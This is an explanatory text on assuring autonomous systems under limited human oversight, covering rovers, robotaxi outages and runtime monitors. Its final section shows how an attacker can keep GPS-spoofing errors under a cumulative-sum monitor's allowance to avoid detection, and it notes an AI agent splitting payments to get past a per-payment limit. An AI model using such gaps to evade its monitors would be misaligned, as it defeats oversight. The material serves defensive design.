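# Safety and security assurance for autonomous systems with limited human oversight

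## Autonomous systems, human oversight and the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include spacecraft, drones, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. Like any other machine, an autonomous system must be safe, meaning it does not cause unacceptable harm, and secure, meaning it withstands attempts to misuse it. Human oversight is a person's ability to notice what a system is doing and to change or stop it in time to make a difference. For many autonomous systems, that ability is weak or missing. Safety and security assurance means building mechanisms to compensate for this and gathering evidence that they work well enough.

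An airliner on autopilot still has a pilot in the cockpit. If the aircraft banks unexpectedly, the pilot can feel it, disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand within seconds. NASA's Perseverance rover has no one on Mars to step in. On 30 October 2026, as the rover powered up for the day, one of its radios failed to send its regular electronic ping to the main computer. After 25 missed pings, or about 100 seconds, the onboard fault protection turned the radio off, switched to a backup and put the rover into safe mode, which shuts down everything inessential (Rabie, *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*, 2026). Mars is on average more than 140 million miles away (L3Harris, *Millions of Miles from Home*, 2026), so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to cross. At that distance, the 100 seconds end long before the first sign of trouble can reach Earth,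 and a command sent back at once takes another twelve and a half minutes to arrive.

### Why people cannot always step in

Communication with distant spacecraft is delayed, and sometimes it is cut off altogether. A Mars rover is out of sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day as Mars rotates, as Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) explains. Every couple of years, the Sun comes between the two planets and interrupts communication for weeks, as Digital Trends' *NASA stops speaking to its Mars robots, but they haven’t fallen out* describes. These gaps are predictable, but NASA unexpectedly lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that had circled Mars since 2014, on 6 December 2025, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025).

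Other systems operate within easy reach of people but move too fast for them to intervene in time. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 60 metres in the two seconds a remote supervisor might need to find the right screen. The car's own computer can also be too slow. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of a vehicle that correctly decides to turn, but does so three seconds after hitting a tree.

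Supervision also becomes harder as the number of systems grows. An operator who can follow one satellite closely cannot do the same for several hundred, and *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) points out that constellations of mass-produced satellites are now normal. Dstl treats exposure to risk as growing with the number of systems in use and the hours they run, so a larger fleet is both harder to supervise and more likely to have something go wrong.

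Sometimes a person could step in, but the owner has chosen to save the labour. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose autonomy replaces human direction about when and where to vacuum. Unlike the other reasons for limited oversight, such as the distance to Mars, this one is a choice the owner can reverse by hiring a supervisor if the evidence for running unattended turns out to be weak.

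### Approving, watching, or finding out afterwards

Suppose an AI agent writes e-mails for a company. It might draft each message and wait for an employee to press "send", so that a person approves every action. It might announce that the message will go out in ten minutes unless somebody objects, so that a person watches and can intervene. Or it might send the message and log it, in which case nobody can intervene before the message is sent.

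These arrangements correspond to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, which *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) reproduces. Up to level 5, the operator either chooses the action or must approve the machine's choice. At level 6, the machine announces its action with plenty of time for the operator to stop it. At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At level 8, it reports only on request, and at levels 9 and 10, it decides whether to report at all.

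The scale describes what a system permits a person to do, which can differ from what the person can manage. A ten-minute window for objections is generous in an office but useless to an operator on Earth supervising a system on Mars, because at the planet's average distance the notice takes longer than that to arrive. A level 6 system whose window is too short for its operator is in practice a level 7 system. A similar problem arises in cars with what SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls conditional automation, where the driver need not monitor the road but must be ready to take over with little notice. Whether that counts as oversight depends on what the driver is doing at the time.

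Specialists do not agree on where along this line a system becomes autonomous. Rouff and Watkins think one could argue for level 7. Dstl reserves the word for systems that use AI to respond to situations nobody programmed for or anticipated, and calls the rest "highly automated". By that definition, Perseverance's ping counter is automated but not autonomous. Baker and Phillips hold that components much simpler than AI can provide many autonomous functions. The broader usage seems better for questions of safety, because nobody on Earth could have approved the radio swap in time, however simple the program behind it. But Dstl's distinction identifies a real difficulty, because the ability to handle the unexpected makes these systems valuable and also makes their behaviour hard to predict and vouch for.

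### Authority comes function by function

Published scales for spacecraft treat autonomy as a matter of degree, although people often speak of a machine as simply autonomous or not. Baker and Phillips propose six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft. The table separates two kinds of authority that their levels combine.

| Level | Faults and risks | Mission plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Craft enters safe mode when a reading goes out of bounds; ground controllers do the rest | Ground plans and commands everything |
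| 1 | Craft also reports its own view of its condition | Ground plans and commands everything |
| 2 | Craft forecasts risks and proposes remedies; ground starts any action | Ground plans and commands |
| 3 | Craft carries out its own remedies without approval | Craft proposes plans; ground approves them |
| 4 | As at level 3 | Craft makes and executes plans, then reports; ground checks regularly |
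| 5 | As at level 3 | Craft sets its own mission parameters as well; ground looks in occasionally |

Baker and Phillips use "authority" to mean control over one's own analysis, organising, deciding and acting. At level 3, a craft has this control over its faults but not its mission. At level 0, the only action it may take without being asked is to enter safe mode.

*Space segment operability* (2025), one of the ECSS engineering standards shared by European space agencies and industry, has separate autonomy scales for carrying out the mission and storing data. The mission scale runs from E1 (real-time control from the ground) through E2 (plans loaded in advance from the ground) and E3 (responses to events) to E4 (replanning toward a goal). On the data scale, a D1 spacecraft keeps only essential data on board during an outage, and a D2 spacecraft keeps all data. A spacecraft can be low on the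 first scale and high on the second. ECSS also requires that controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and that in normal operation a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it back on.

Engineers can deliberately split authority between a spacecraft and its ground controllers, as they do with safe mode. Under the ECSS rules, a spacecraft can enter safe mode by itself, and this permission is on by default, but ground controllers decide when it leaves. In October, Perseverance's computer likewise put the rover into safe mode, and engineers brought it out. Engineers also routinely delegate single tasks. According to NASA, AI planned the rover's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 without input from human route planners, but this doesn't establish much about who makes the mission's other decisions.

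A level describes roles and should not be read as a safety rating. Baker and Phillips offer their levels mainly to explain spacecraft to lawmakers and the public, and the levels do not account for the complexity of the craft, its surroundings or its tasks. Two level 4 spacecraft could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to trust.

### One lost position, two explanations

A delivery drone that steers by satellite positioning may suddenly calculate that it is 300 metres east of its true position. Its receiver may have broken, or someone nearby may be spoofing it by transmitting a counterfeit signal that drowns out the satellites. The data available to the drone can look identical in both cases.

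*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the cause of an error, here the broken receiver. An *error* is a wrong internal state, here the false position in the computer. A *failure* is a visible departure from the service the system should provide, here the drone leaving its route. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the computer may compare the false position with its motion sensors and reject it, so that no failure follows. Protective mechanisms mostly work by keeping faults from leading to failures.

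Spoofing fits the same chain with one addition. Avižienis and colleagues classify the counterfeit signal as an external fault, and say that an external fault can do harm only if an internal fault lets it in. They call that internal fault a *vulnerability*. The drone's vulnerability is that its receiver cannot check who sent the signal. A narrower usage, which is common and less confusing, defines a fault as a defect or disturbance inside the system and an attack as what someone does to exploit or create a fault.

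*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause. A drone crashing into a crowd is a safety matter whether its receiver broke or someone spoofed the signal. *Security* is protection against people or programs that deliberately try to misuse or disrupt the system. It covers spoofing but not accidental breakage, and it applies even if the spoofer only wants to steal the parcel and nobody gets hurt. A spare receiver solves the problem of a broken one but may not help against spoofing, because it picks up the same counterfeit signal. Spoofing also differs from ordinary wear because the attacker chooses the place and time.

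*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure. Dstl distinguishes this from a guarantee and asks for evidence both from tests that confirm good behaviour and from determined attempts to make the system misbehave. According to its guide, anyone who finds no unfavourable evidence has probably not looked hard enough. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and needs revisiting as that context changes. For example, a thousand trouble-free flights over farmland, where nobody had a reason to interfere, would give the drone's owner a good deal of evidence about the risk of a broken receiver but almost none about the risk of spoofing.

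### From detection to recovery

A person who takes over a malfunctioning machine sees that something is wrong, stops it from getting worse, brings the machine to a condition where there is time to think, and then fixes the problem, almost without noticing the individual steps. An unattended system has to carry out these steps separately, and each step depends on the result of the one before it.

Detection must describe the anomaly as well as raise an alarm. ECSS requires every anomaly report to identify the anomaly, give its time and include a record of the readings behind it. Without these details, there is no way to tell which part to contain. Containment then keeps the fault from spreading by switching off the suspect part or cutting its influence over the rest of the system. It must also pass on an accurate account of what still works. Suppose the drone's computer stops using the satellite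 position for steering, but a separate "return home" routine does not receive this information. The routine will then plot the course home from the wrong position.

The safer state varies with the machine. For a spacecraft it is safe mode, and for a driverless car it is what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, often a stop at the roadside. The safer state is meant to give people time to respond. ECSS defines safe mode as a condition that the craft can sustain by itself for significantly longer than controllers need to react, with communications open throughout. Safe mode must provide that time for recovery, along with a known configuration and a record of why the craft entered it.

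Recovery restores the service, or as much of it as the remaining equipment allows. It must also update the system's record of its own health, because the system may be less capable than it was before the fault. After engineers brought Perseverance out of safe mode, they found the backup radio transmitting at about half its expected power. They stopped using both radios and switched to a slower direct link to Earth, pausing science to leave room for diagnostic data. The steps can overlap. The rover's switch to the backup radio was part of recovery, and it happened before any engineer knew of the fault.

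Getting the early steps right does not ensure the last one. Within a week of the rover's trouble, NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter went into safe mode after one of the spinning wheels that turn it stopped. It came out two days later. Odyssey needs three such wheels, and one of its original four had already failed in 2013. Rabie gives the team's estimate that thruster fuel alone would keep the orbiter properly oriented for one to two months. On 8 December NASA (2026) reported that Perseverance had returned to science and that Odyssey's mission was over.

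ECSS organizes fault handling as a hierarchy of levels, with controllers on the ground at the top. Each fault goes first to the lowest level that can deal with it, and passes to the next level if it cannot be resolved there. For every failure the designers anticipate, the spacecraft must either correct it automatically or send the controllers a clear and timely message. When the controllers are out of reach, a message cannot help until contact returns, so the spacecraft has to survive until then using only its onboard levels.

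## Why failures cost more when nobody can step in

A person who can step in is another layer of protection. Like the onboard layers of a spacecraft, that person stops some faults and misses others. Engineers call the share of dangerous faults that a layer catches and handles in time its *coverage*. Once they have measured a person's coverage, they can work out how much protection is lost when the person leaves and how much the machine has to supply instead.

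### The person as a protective layer

Suppose that dangerous faults, meaning faults that will do harm unless something stops them, arise at a rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), and that a protective layer has coverage *c*. Harm then occurs at the rate

λ(1 − *c*)

Imagine a self-driving shuttle bus that develops a dangerous fault once every 1,000 hours of driving. An attendant on board catches 99% of these faults, and the rest cause accidents, so there is one accident every 100,000 hours. If the company removes the attendant and changes nothing else, there is one every 1,000 hours. For a fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day in total, that means going from one accident every 100 days to one a day.

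The company can offset that factor of 100 by fitting automatic protection that also catches 99% of dangerous faults, or by redesigning the bus so that such faults are 100 times rarer. It can also combine the two, for instance by making faults ten times rarer and catching 90% of the rest. When coverage is close to 100%, small changes have a large effect. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the harm because twice as many dangerous faults go uncaught.

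Most real systems have both automatic protection and a human attendant. If the automation catches 90% of dangerous faults and the attendant catches 99% of the remainder, only one fault in 1,000 does harm. But the 99% figure has to hold for the faults that the automation misses, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. If the automation and the attendant both watch the road through the same camera, a dirty lens obscures the view for both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason.

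The company can estimate the attendant's coverage by staging faults on a closed track and counting how many the attendant catches. It would need about 300 staged faults with no misses to show, with 95% confidence, that coverage is at least 99%. That result would apply only to the kinds of fault the company staged.

### Enough time to matter

A person can prevent harm only if there is time, which gives a second condition:

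time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

If a shuttle bus starts drifting at half a metre a second towards a kerb 90 centimetres away, it will hit the kerb in 1.8 seconds. An attendant who takes half a second to feel the drift, 0.4 seconds to decide and another half second to turn the wheel needs 1.4 seconds, which is fast enough to keep the bus on the road. A remote supervisor who needs two seconds just to find the right screen is too late, so their coverage for this fault is zero, even though they may be the better driver. Coverage therefore depends on the person, their position and the fault, and a figure measured in the driver's seat is a poor guide to the same person's coverage at a desk.

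Late help can still be useful, depending on how the damage grows. Sometimes the loss is small until a deadline and total after it. If a spacecraft's solar panels have turned away from the Sun and its battery lasts four hours, almost nothing is lost if help comes in three hours, but the whole spacecraft is lost if help takes five.

On a road, the damage builds up from the first minute. Suppose a stopped car blocks a lane that ten vehicles a minute would otherwise use. After two minutes, 20 vehicles are waiting and have lost a total of 20 vehicle-minutes, because each has waited one minute on average. After 40 minutes, 400 vehicles are waiting and have lost 8,000 vehicle-minutes. A blockage that lasts 20 times as long causes 400 times as much delay, because both the number of vehicles and their average wait grow. Damage can grow even faster when each affected part affects others, as happens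 when a computer worm spreads. An AI agent can also take many harmful actions before a responder has read the first alert.

### How the car standard counts on the driver

Car makers have long allowed for the driver in their safety calculations. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. *Severity* is how badly it could hurt someone, *exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and *controllability* is how likely the driver or other people on the road are to avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine the required integrity level, from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Hazards that rate below A need only ordinary quality management.

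The table shows how controllability affects a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings, one that could kill someone and arises in everyday driving.

| Controllability | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

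Moving from C1 to C3 thus raises the requirement by two levels, although the part and the fault are the same. One of the standard's suggested targets limits random hardware failures to one dangerous failure in ten million hours at level B and one in 100 million at level D, a factor of ten. The shuttle bus needed a factor of 100. The two factors can differ because the levels are broad classes and are not calculated from the formula λ(1 − *c*). A higher level also brings stricter methods for writing and testing software, where an hourly failure rate means little.

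A fault that engineers rated C1 because any driver could simply brake may rate C3 in a car with no driver. Other road users might still get out of the way, but the C1 rating depended mostly on the driver.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A car can also cause trouble while working exactly as intended, if it meets conditions its designers did not plan for. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard, and a large example occurred in San Francisco at the end of 2025.

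### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights in the affected districts went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a query to *remote assistance*, people who answer a vehicle's questions from a distance and usually do not steer it. The car then waits at the junction until somebody confirms that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

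The first traffic signals failed around noon, but Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it had no notable problems at dark junctions until about 5 p.m. The cars then sent far more confirmation requests than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stopped at dark junctions to wait for them, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

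The cars had obstructed the city's emergency services well before that. Dispatch records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. and had to spend time moving a Waymo so that other fire engines could get in. At 5.14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and it was 40 minutes late. Staff rang Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5.28 to ask for the car to be moved, and again at 5.55 to ask when a crew would arrive.

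Another Waymo fully blocked a street near a building fire that evening. At 5.32 p.m. the city messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo's staff shortage created this extra work for the city. SFMTA reports that dispatchers spent most of the time on hold, on a day when emergency operators were taking about 40% more calls than usual.

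In its filing on the event, Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events", a regulatory term for stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was just under two stops per car. Officials and journalists have often described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, as SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, did in its account of a March 2026 hearing. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but in at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car by hand.

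Waymo's total also includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a long stop. The cars could handle most dark junctions, and the trouble came from the minority of cases in which a car stood waiting.

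None of these figures measures how much disruption the cars caused. A two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once, though the longer one can cause other drivers hundreds of times as much delay. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the March hearing to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. These individual delays are much better established than any total. SFMTA believes the counts are too low because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork, but it also acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

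Most of the incident reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not help cars that were already waiting for an answer.

### Too many questions at once

The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company would not give the ratio of assistants to cars, so outsiders can't tell how close the assistants normally are to their limit. But a hypothetical fleet shows how a team that keeps up for months can fall an hour behind within minutes.

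Suppose a company runs 1,500 cars, and its helpers can clear 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every two hours of driving, so the fleet sends 750 requests an hour. During a power outage, each car needs clearance after every five minutes of driving. If answers came instantly, the fleet would send 18,000 requests an hour, 15 times what the helpers can handle.

The answers cannot come instantly, because the helpers clear 20 cars a minute and need 75 minutes to get through all 1,500. In each 75-minute cycle, a car drives for five minutes and waits for 70, so at any moment about 100 cars are moving and 1,400 are standing still. The backlog forms almost at once, because every car sends its first request within five minutes of the change.

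Adding cars to this fleet would only lengthen the queue. The helpers clear 20 cars a minute and each car drives for five minutes before it needs help again, so the number moving stays at 100. Doubling the number of helpers would cut the cycle to 37.5 minutes, but each car would still spend more than half an hour of it waiting. To keep the whole fleet moving, the company would need 15 times as many helpers, ready at a few minutes' notice for an event that might happen once a year. Reducing how often the cars need help would be far cheaper. If each car again needed help only once every two hours, the original helpers would be enough.

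It would be a mistake to plan such a fleet as if the cars' requests for help were independent. On ordinary days the requests are spread out, because one car meeting a badly parked lorry has no effect on whether another car across town meets one too. But a blackout causes the same problem for every car at the same time. The helpers' coverage may then be very poor, even if it is excellent when a single car has a problem.

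The order in which helpers answer the cars also matters. Suppose 20 of the 1,400 waiting cars are blocking ambulances or fire engines. If the helpers clear those first, everybody else waits one minute longer. If they work in order of arrival, an ambulance may sit behind one of those cars for over an hour. Soon after the blackout, Smith openly speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have caused longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would have. Pictures from that evening gave some reason to think so. They showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and answering a car is no use until the one in front of it has moved. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

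Waymo's cars did not need clearance at every signal, so the real queue was less severe than the invented one. But dispatchers on the hotline formed a second queue, also waiting for a person at Waymo, and they were often calling about cars stuck in the first.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, a large part of another driverless fleet stopped, apparently for a different reason. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, runs one of its largest operations in Wuhan. At 8.57 p.m. on 31 March, police there began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

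Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Nobody answered when Lu called customer service, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

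The cause remains unconfirmed. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, a term that could cover almost any fault. An automated message in Lu's car cited a network issue. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that because the cars stopped together, a breakdown in communication with the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A commentary published 100 days after the event, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered a programmed stop. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted. Lost contact is the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is an automated message, remarks by customer service staff and the judgment of outsiders.

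If that explanation is right, Wuhan and San Francisco need different remedies. In San Francisco, remote assistants received the cars' requests for help but could not answer them quickly enough, so more assistants would have shortened the wait. In Wuhan, more assistants would not have helped, because every affected car would have lost its connection to them at the same moment. Only something on board could have replaced their help. Passengers' difficulty in reaching anyone suggests that customer service was also overloaded, so Wuhan may have had both problems.

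China stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Companies could therefore not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed shut during the investigation, and three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety and step up monitoring. Rival companies' existing services kept running.

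*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the freeze on permits had ended by late July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads and less traffic. FintecDaily found that passengers could get rides in one of those districts, while people in another waited a long time and no car accepted their orders.

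In August, the industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The version submitted for approval in June is directly relevant to the Wuhan stoppage. According to the 100-day commentary, it requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote helpers. Later in August, the national legislature began considering a revised road traffic law under which the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for dealing with traffic violations a car commits while driving itself. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) presents the bill as a way of keeping up with a fast-growing industry,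 which gives little reason to attribute it to the Wuhan stoppage.

### The case for relying on people less

There is a serious argument that people are often a poor layer of protection, and that building a system around them can make it worse. This challenges the discussion so far, which has treated the person as a valuable layer whose loss the machine must make up for.

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a classic paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But the paper cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who seldom controls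 the machine by hand will be less able to do so in an emergency, which is likely to be an unusual one.

In the formula, Bainbridge's point is that *c* depends on λ. Suppose engineers make the shuttle bus's dangerous faults ten times rarer, so that they occur once in 10,000 hours. The attendant now has so little to do that coverage falls from 99% to 90%. Harm still occurs once in 100,000 hours, as it did before the improvement. A company that still assumed 99% coverage would believe its buses were ten times safer than they are.

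This is a good reason to measure the attendant's coverage regularly instead of assuming it, but not a reason to remove the attendant. Even at 90% coverage, removing the attendant would make harm ten times as frequent. Bainbridge's argument applies less directly to remote assistants, who mostly wait for a car to send a question and do not have to spot the problem themselves. However, they cannot help with a danger that the car has failed to notice.

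Crash statistics offer a more direct challenge. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative told the city's supervisors that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers did, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If that figure is right, most of the advantage must come from the car's own driving, because a remote assistant cannot prevent a collision that is two seconds away. Taking the person out of the driver's seat would then have prevented more dangerous situations than it left with nobody to step in.

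The figure is the company's own, and it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Motorway driving produces fewer crashes per mile than city driving, for example, so a fair comparison needs similar roads. Serious crashes are also rare, so chance can affect the result. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 17 serious crashes over a certain distance and the driverless cars had two. That is an 88% reduction, but with only two crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 99%, so the driverless cars would very probably still be safer.

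Such crash rate comparisons set human drivers against cars supported by remote assistants, hotline staff and retrieval crews, so a low crash rate is not evidence that the cars would do equally well without that support. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as when a car stops in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's cars could well be much safer than human drivers on an average day and much more troublesome during a blackout, when, unlike human drivers, they may all stop to wait for help from the same 70 people.

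The best evidence for the opposing view also comes from San Francisco. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, but some stood in the junction waiting for a person's confirmation. Waymo responded by involving people less. Its product director told the March hearing that during a region-wide outage, the company can now notify the fleet so that cars need not contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden jumps in such requests, so that staff can respond before a backlog builds.

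Whether this makes the streets safer overall depends on how often the assistants were preventing mistakes. If the cars had asked about all 7,000 crossings and the assistants had approved every one, the checks would have caused delay without preventing any mistakes. If the assistants had instead held back one car in 100, they would have stopped 70 cars from entering a dark junction at the wrong moment, which might justify some delay. The congestion on 20 December shows that the checks caused serious delays that evening, but not whether they were useful.

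The cars also needed people for more than the confirmations. At least 63 times, someone had to go and retrieve a car. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while SFMTA found records of at least four and suspected many more. Bainbridge had warned that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In San Francisco, some of those tasks fell to firefighters who did not work for the company and were already dealing with an emergency.

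## Detecting faults and attacks during operation

An attendant on a shuttle bus can notice a fault from an odd vibration or a late turn. An unattended machine depends on *monitors*, components that check during operation whether the machine or its surroundings are outside acceptable limits. Different monitors compare measurements with written rules, predictions, or patterns in past data. When a monitor raises an alarm, a separate controller responds.

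### Written rules

A rule-based monitor checks measurements such as distance, speed and battery charge against conditions that engineers write in advance. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Young and Dill on drones and other automated aircraft, describes the general scheme, in which the monitor receives a logical specification and a running record of the system's state and produces an alert when the record does not satisfy the specification.

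Besides checking whether a system has broken a rule, a monitor can compute a margin, which measures how close the system is to breaking it. Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres from a mast, and readings taken a second apart put it at 42, 37, 33 and 31 metres. The rule holds every time, but the margin shrinks from 12 metres to 7, 3 and then 1. A monitor that tracks the margin can raise an alarm before the drone breaks the rule. If the rule must hold for a whole flight, the margin for the flight is the smallest one recorded.

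For a rule with a deadline, the monitor uses the largest margin instead, because meeting the limit once is enough. Suppose the drone must slow to below 5 metres a second within three seconds of approaching the mast, and its speed after each second is 8, 6.5 and 4.6. The margins are −3, −1.5 and 0.4, so the drone has kept the rule by 0.4 metres a second. But the monitor could not confirm this until the third second. If the drone had still been too fast, the alarm would have come only then, with the drone already close to the mast.

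Rule-based monitors are easy to inspect, because an engineer can read the rule and check the short program that tests it. Their main weakness is that they cover only what somebody thought to write down. An AI agent with a limit of £500 per payment can spend £4,500 in a day by making ten payments of £450. Catching this would require another rule that limits the daily total.

Monitors also depend on correct inputs. In the earlier spoofing example, the drone calculated its position as 300 metres east of its true position. If the mast is 20 metres west of the real drone and the minimum separation is 30 metres, the monitor calculates a distance of 320 metres and a margin of 290 metres, although the drone is already ten metres too close.

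### Comparing readings with a prediction

A prediction-based monitor can sometimes catch a false position, because it uses a second source of information. Its inputs are a sensor reading and whatever the system needs to predict that reading, such as the commands it has sent to its motors. A model, often one based on physics, calculates what the sensor should show. The difference is the *residual*:

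r = y − ŷ

Here y is the actual reading and ŷ ("y-hat") is the predicted one. If the drone's motion sensors imply that it flew 12 metres north in the last second and the satellite receiver gives 15, the residual is 3 metres.

Some residual is normal, because sensors and models are imperfect. An alarm that goes off only when a single residual is very large will miss a moderate error that persists. The cumulative-sum test catches such errors by adding up the excess:

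S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here k is the index of the reading, |r(k)| is the absolute value of the residual, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of small residuals can't offset the larger ones caused by a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

The table follows seven readings with an allowance of 2 metres and a threshold of 5.

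| Reading | Residual (metres) | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2 + 3.5 − 2 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 + 4 − 2 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The odd reading at step 3 has no lasting effect because the next one is normal. The error that begins at step 5 sets off the alarm two readings later, although no single residual is above 4 metres. A simple alarm for any residual above 5 metres would never have gone off.

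The same formula shows how large a residual an attacker can cause without being detected. If S starts at zero and |r| never exceeds b, then S + |r| − b is zero or less at every reading, so S stays at zero. A spoofer who keeps the residual at 1.9 metres, just under the allowance, will not set off the alarm, however long the attack lasts.

How much harm the spoofer can do depends on how the drone predicts its position. If the drone starts each prediction from the last accepted position, the spoofer can move the apparent position by another 1.9 metres every second, and the error reaches 300 metres in under three minutes. If the drone instead predicts its position from the launch point using only its motion sensors, the residuals grow to 1.9, 3.8 and 5.7 metres, and the alarm goes off at the third reading. But small errors in the motion sensors also add up over a flight, so this method will eventually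 raise false alarms.

Lowering the allowance b leaves the spoofer less room, but setting it too low causes false alarms. If ordinary residuals average 1.2 metres and engineers set b at 1 metre, S rises by about 0.2 metres per reading in normal flight and crosses the threshold after roughly 25 readings. Engineers therefore have to set b above the ordinary error, and a careful attacker can avoid detection by adding an error smaller than the difference.

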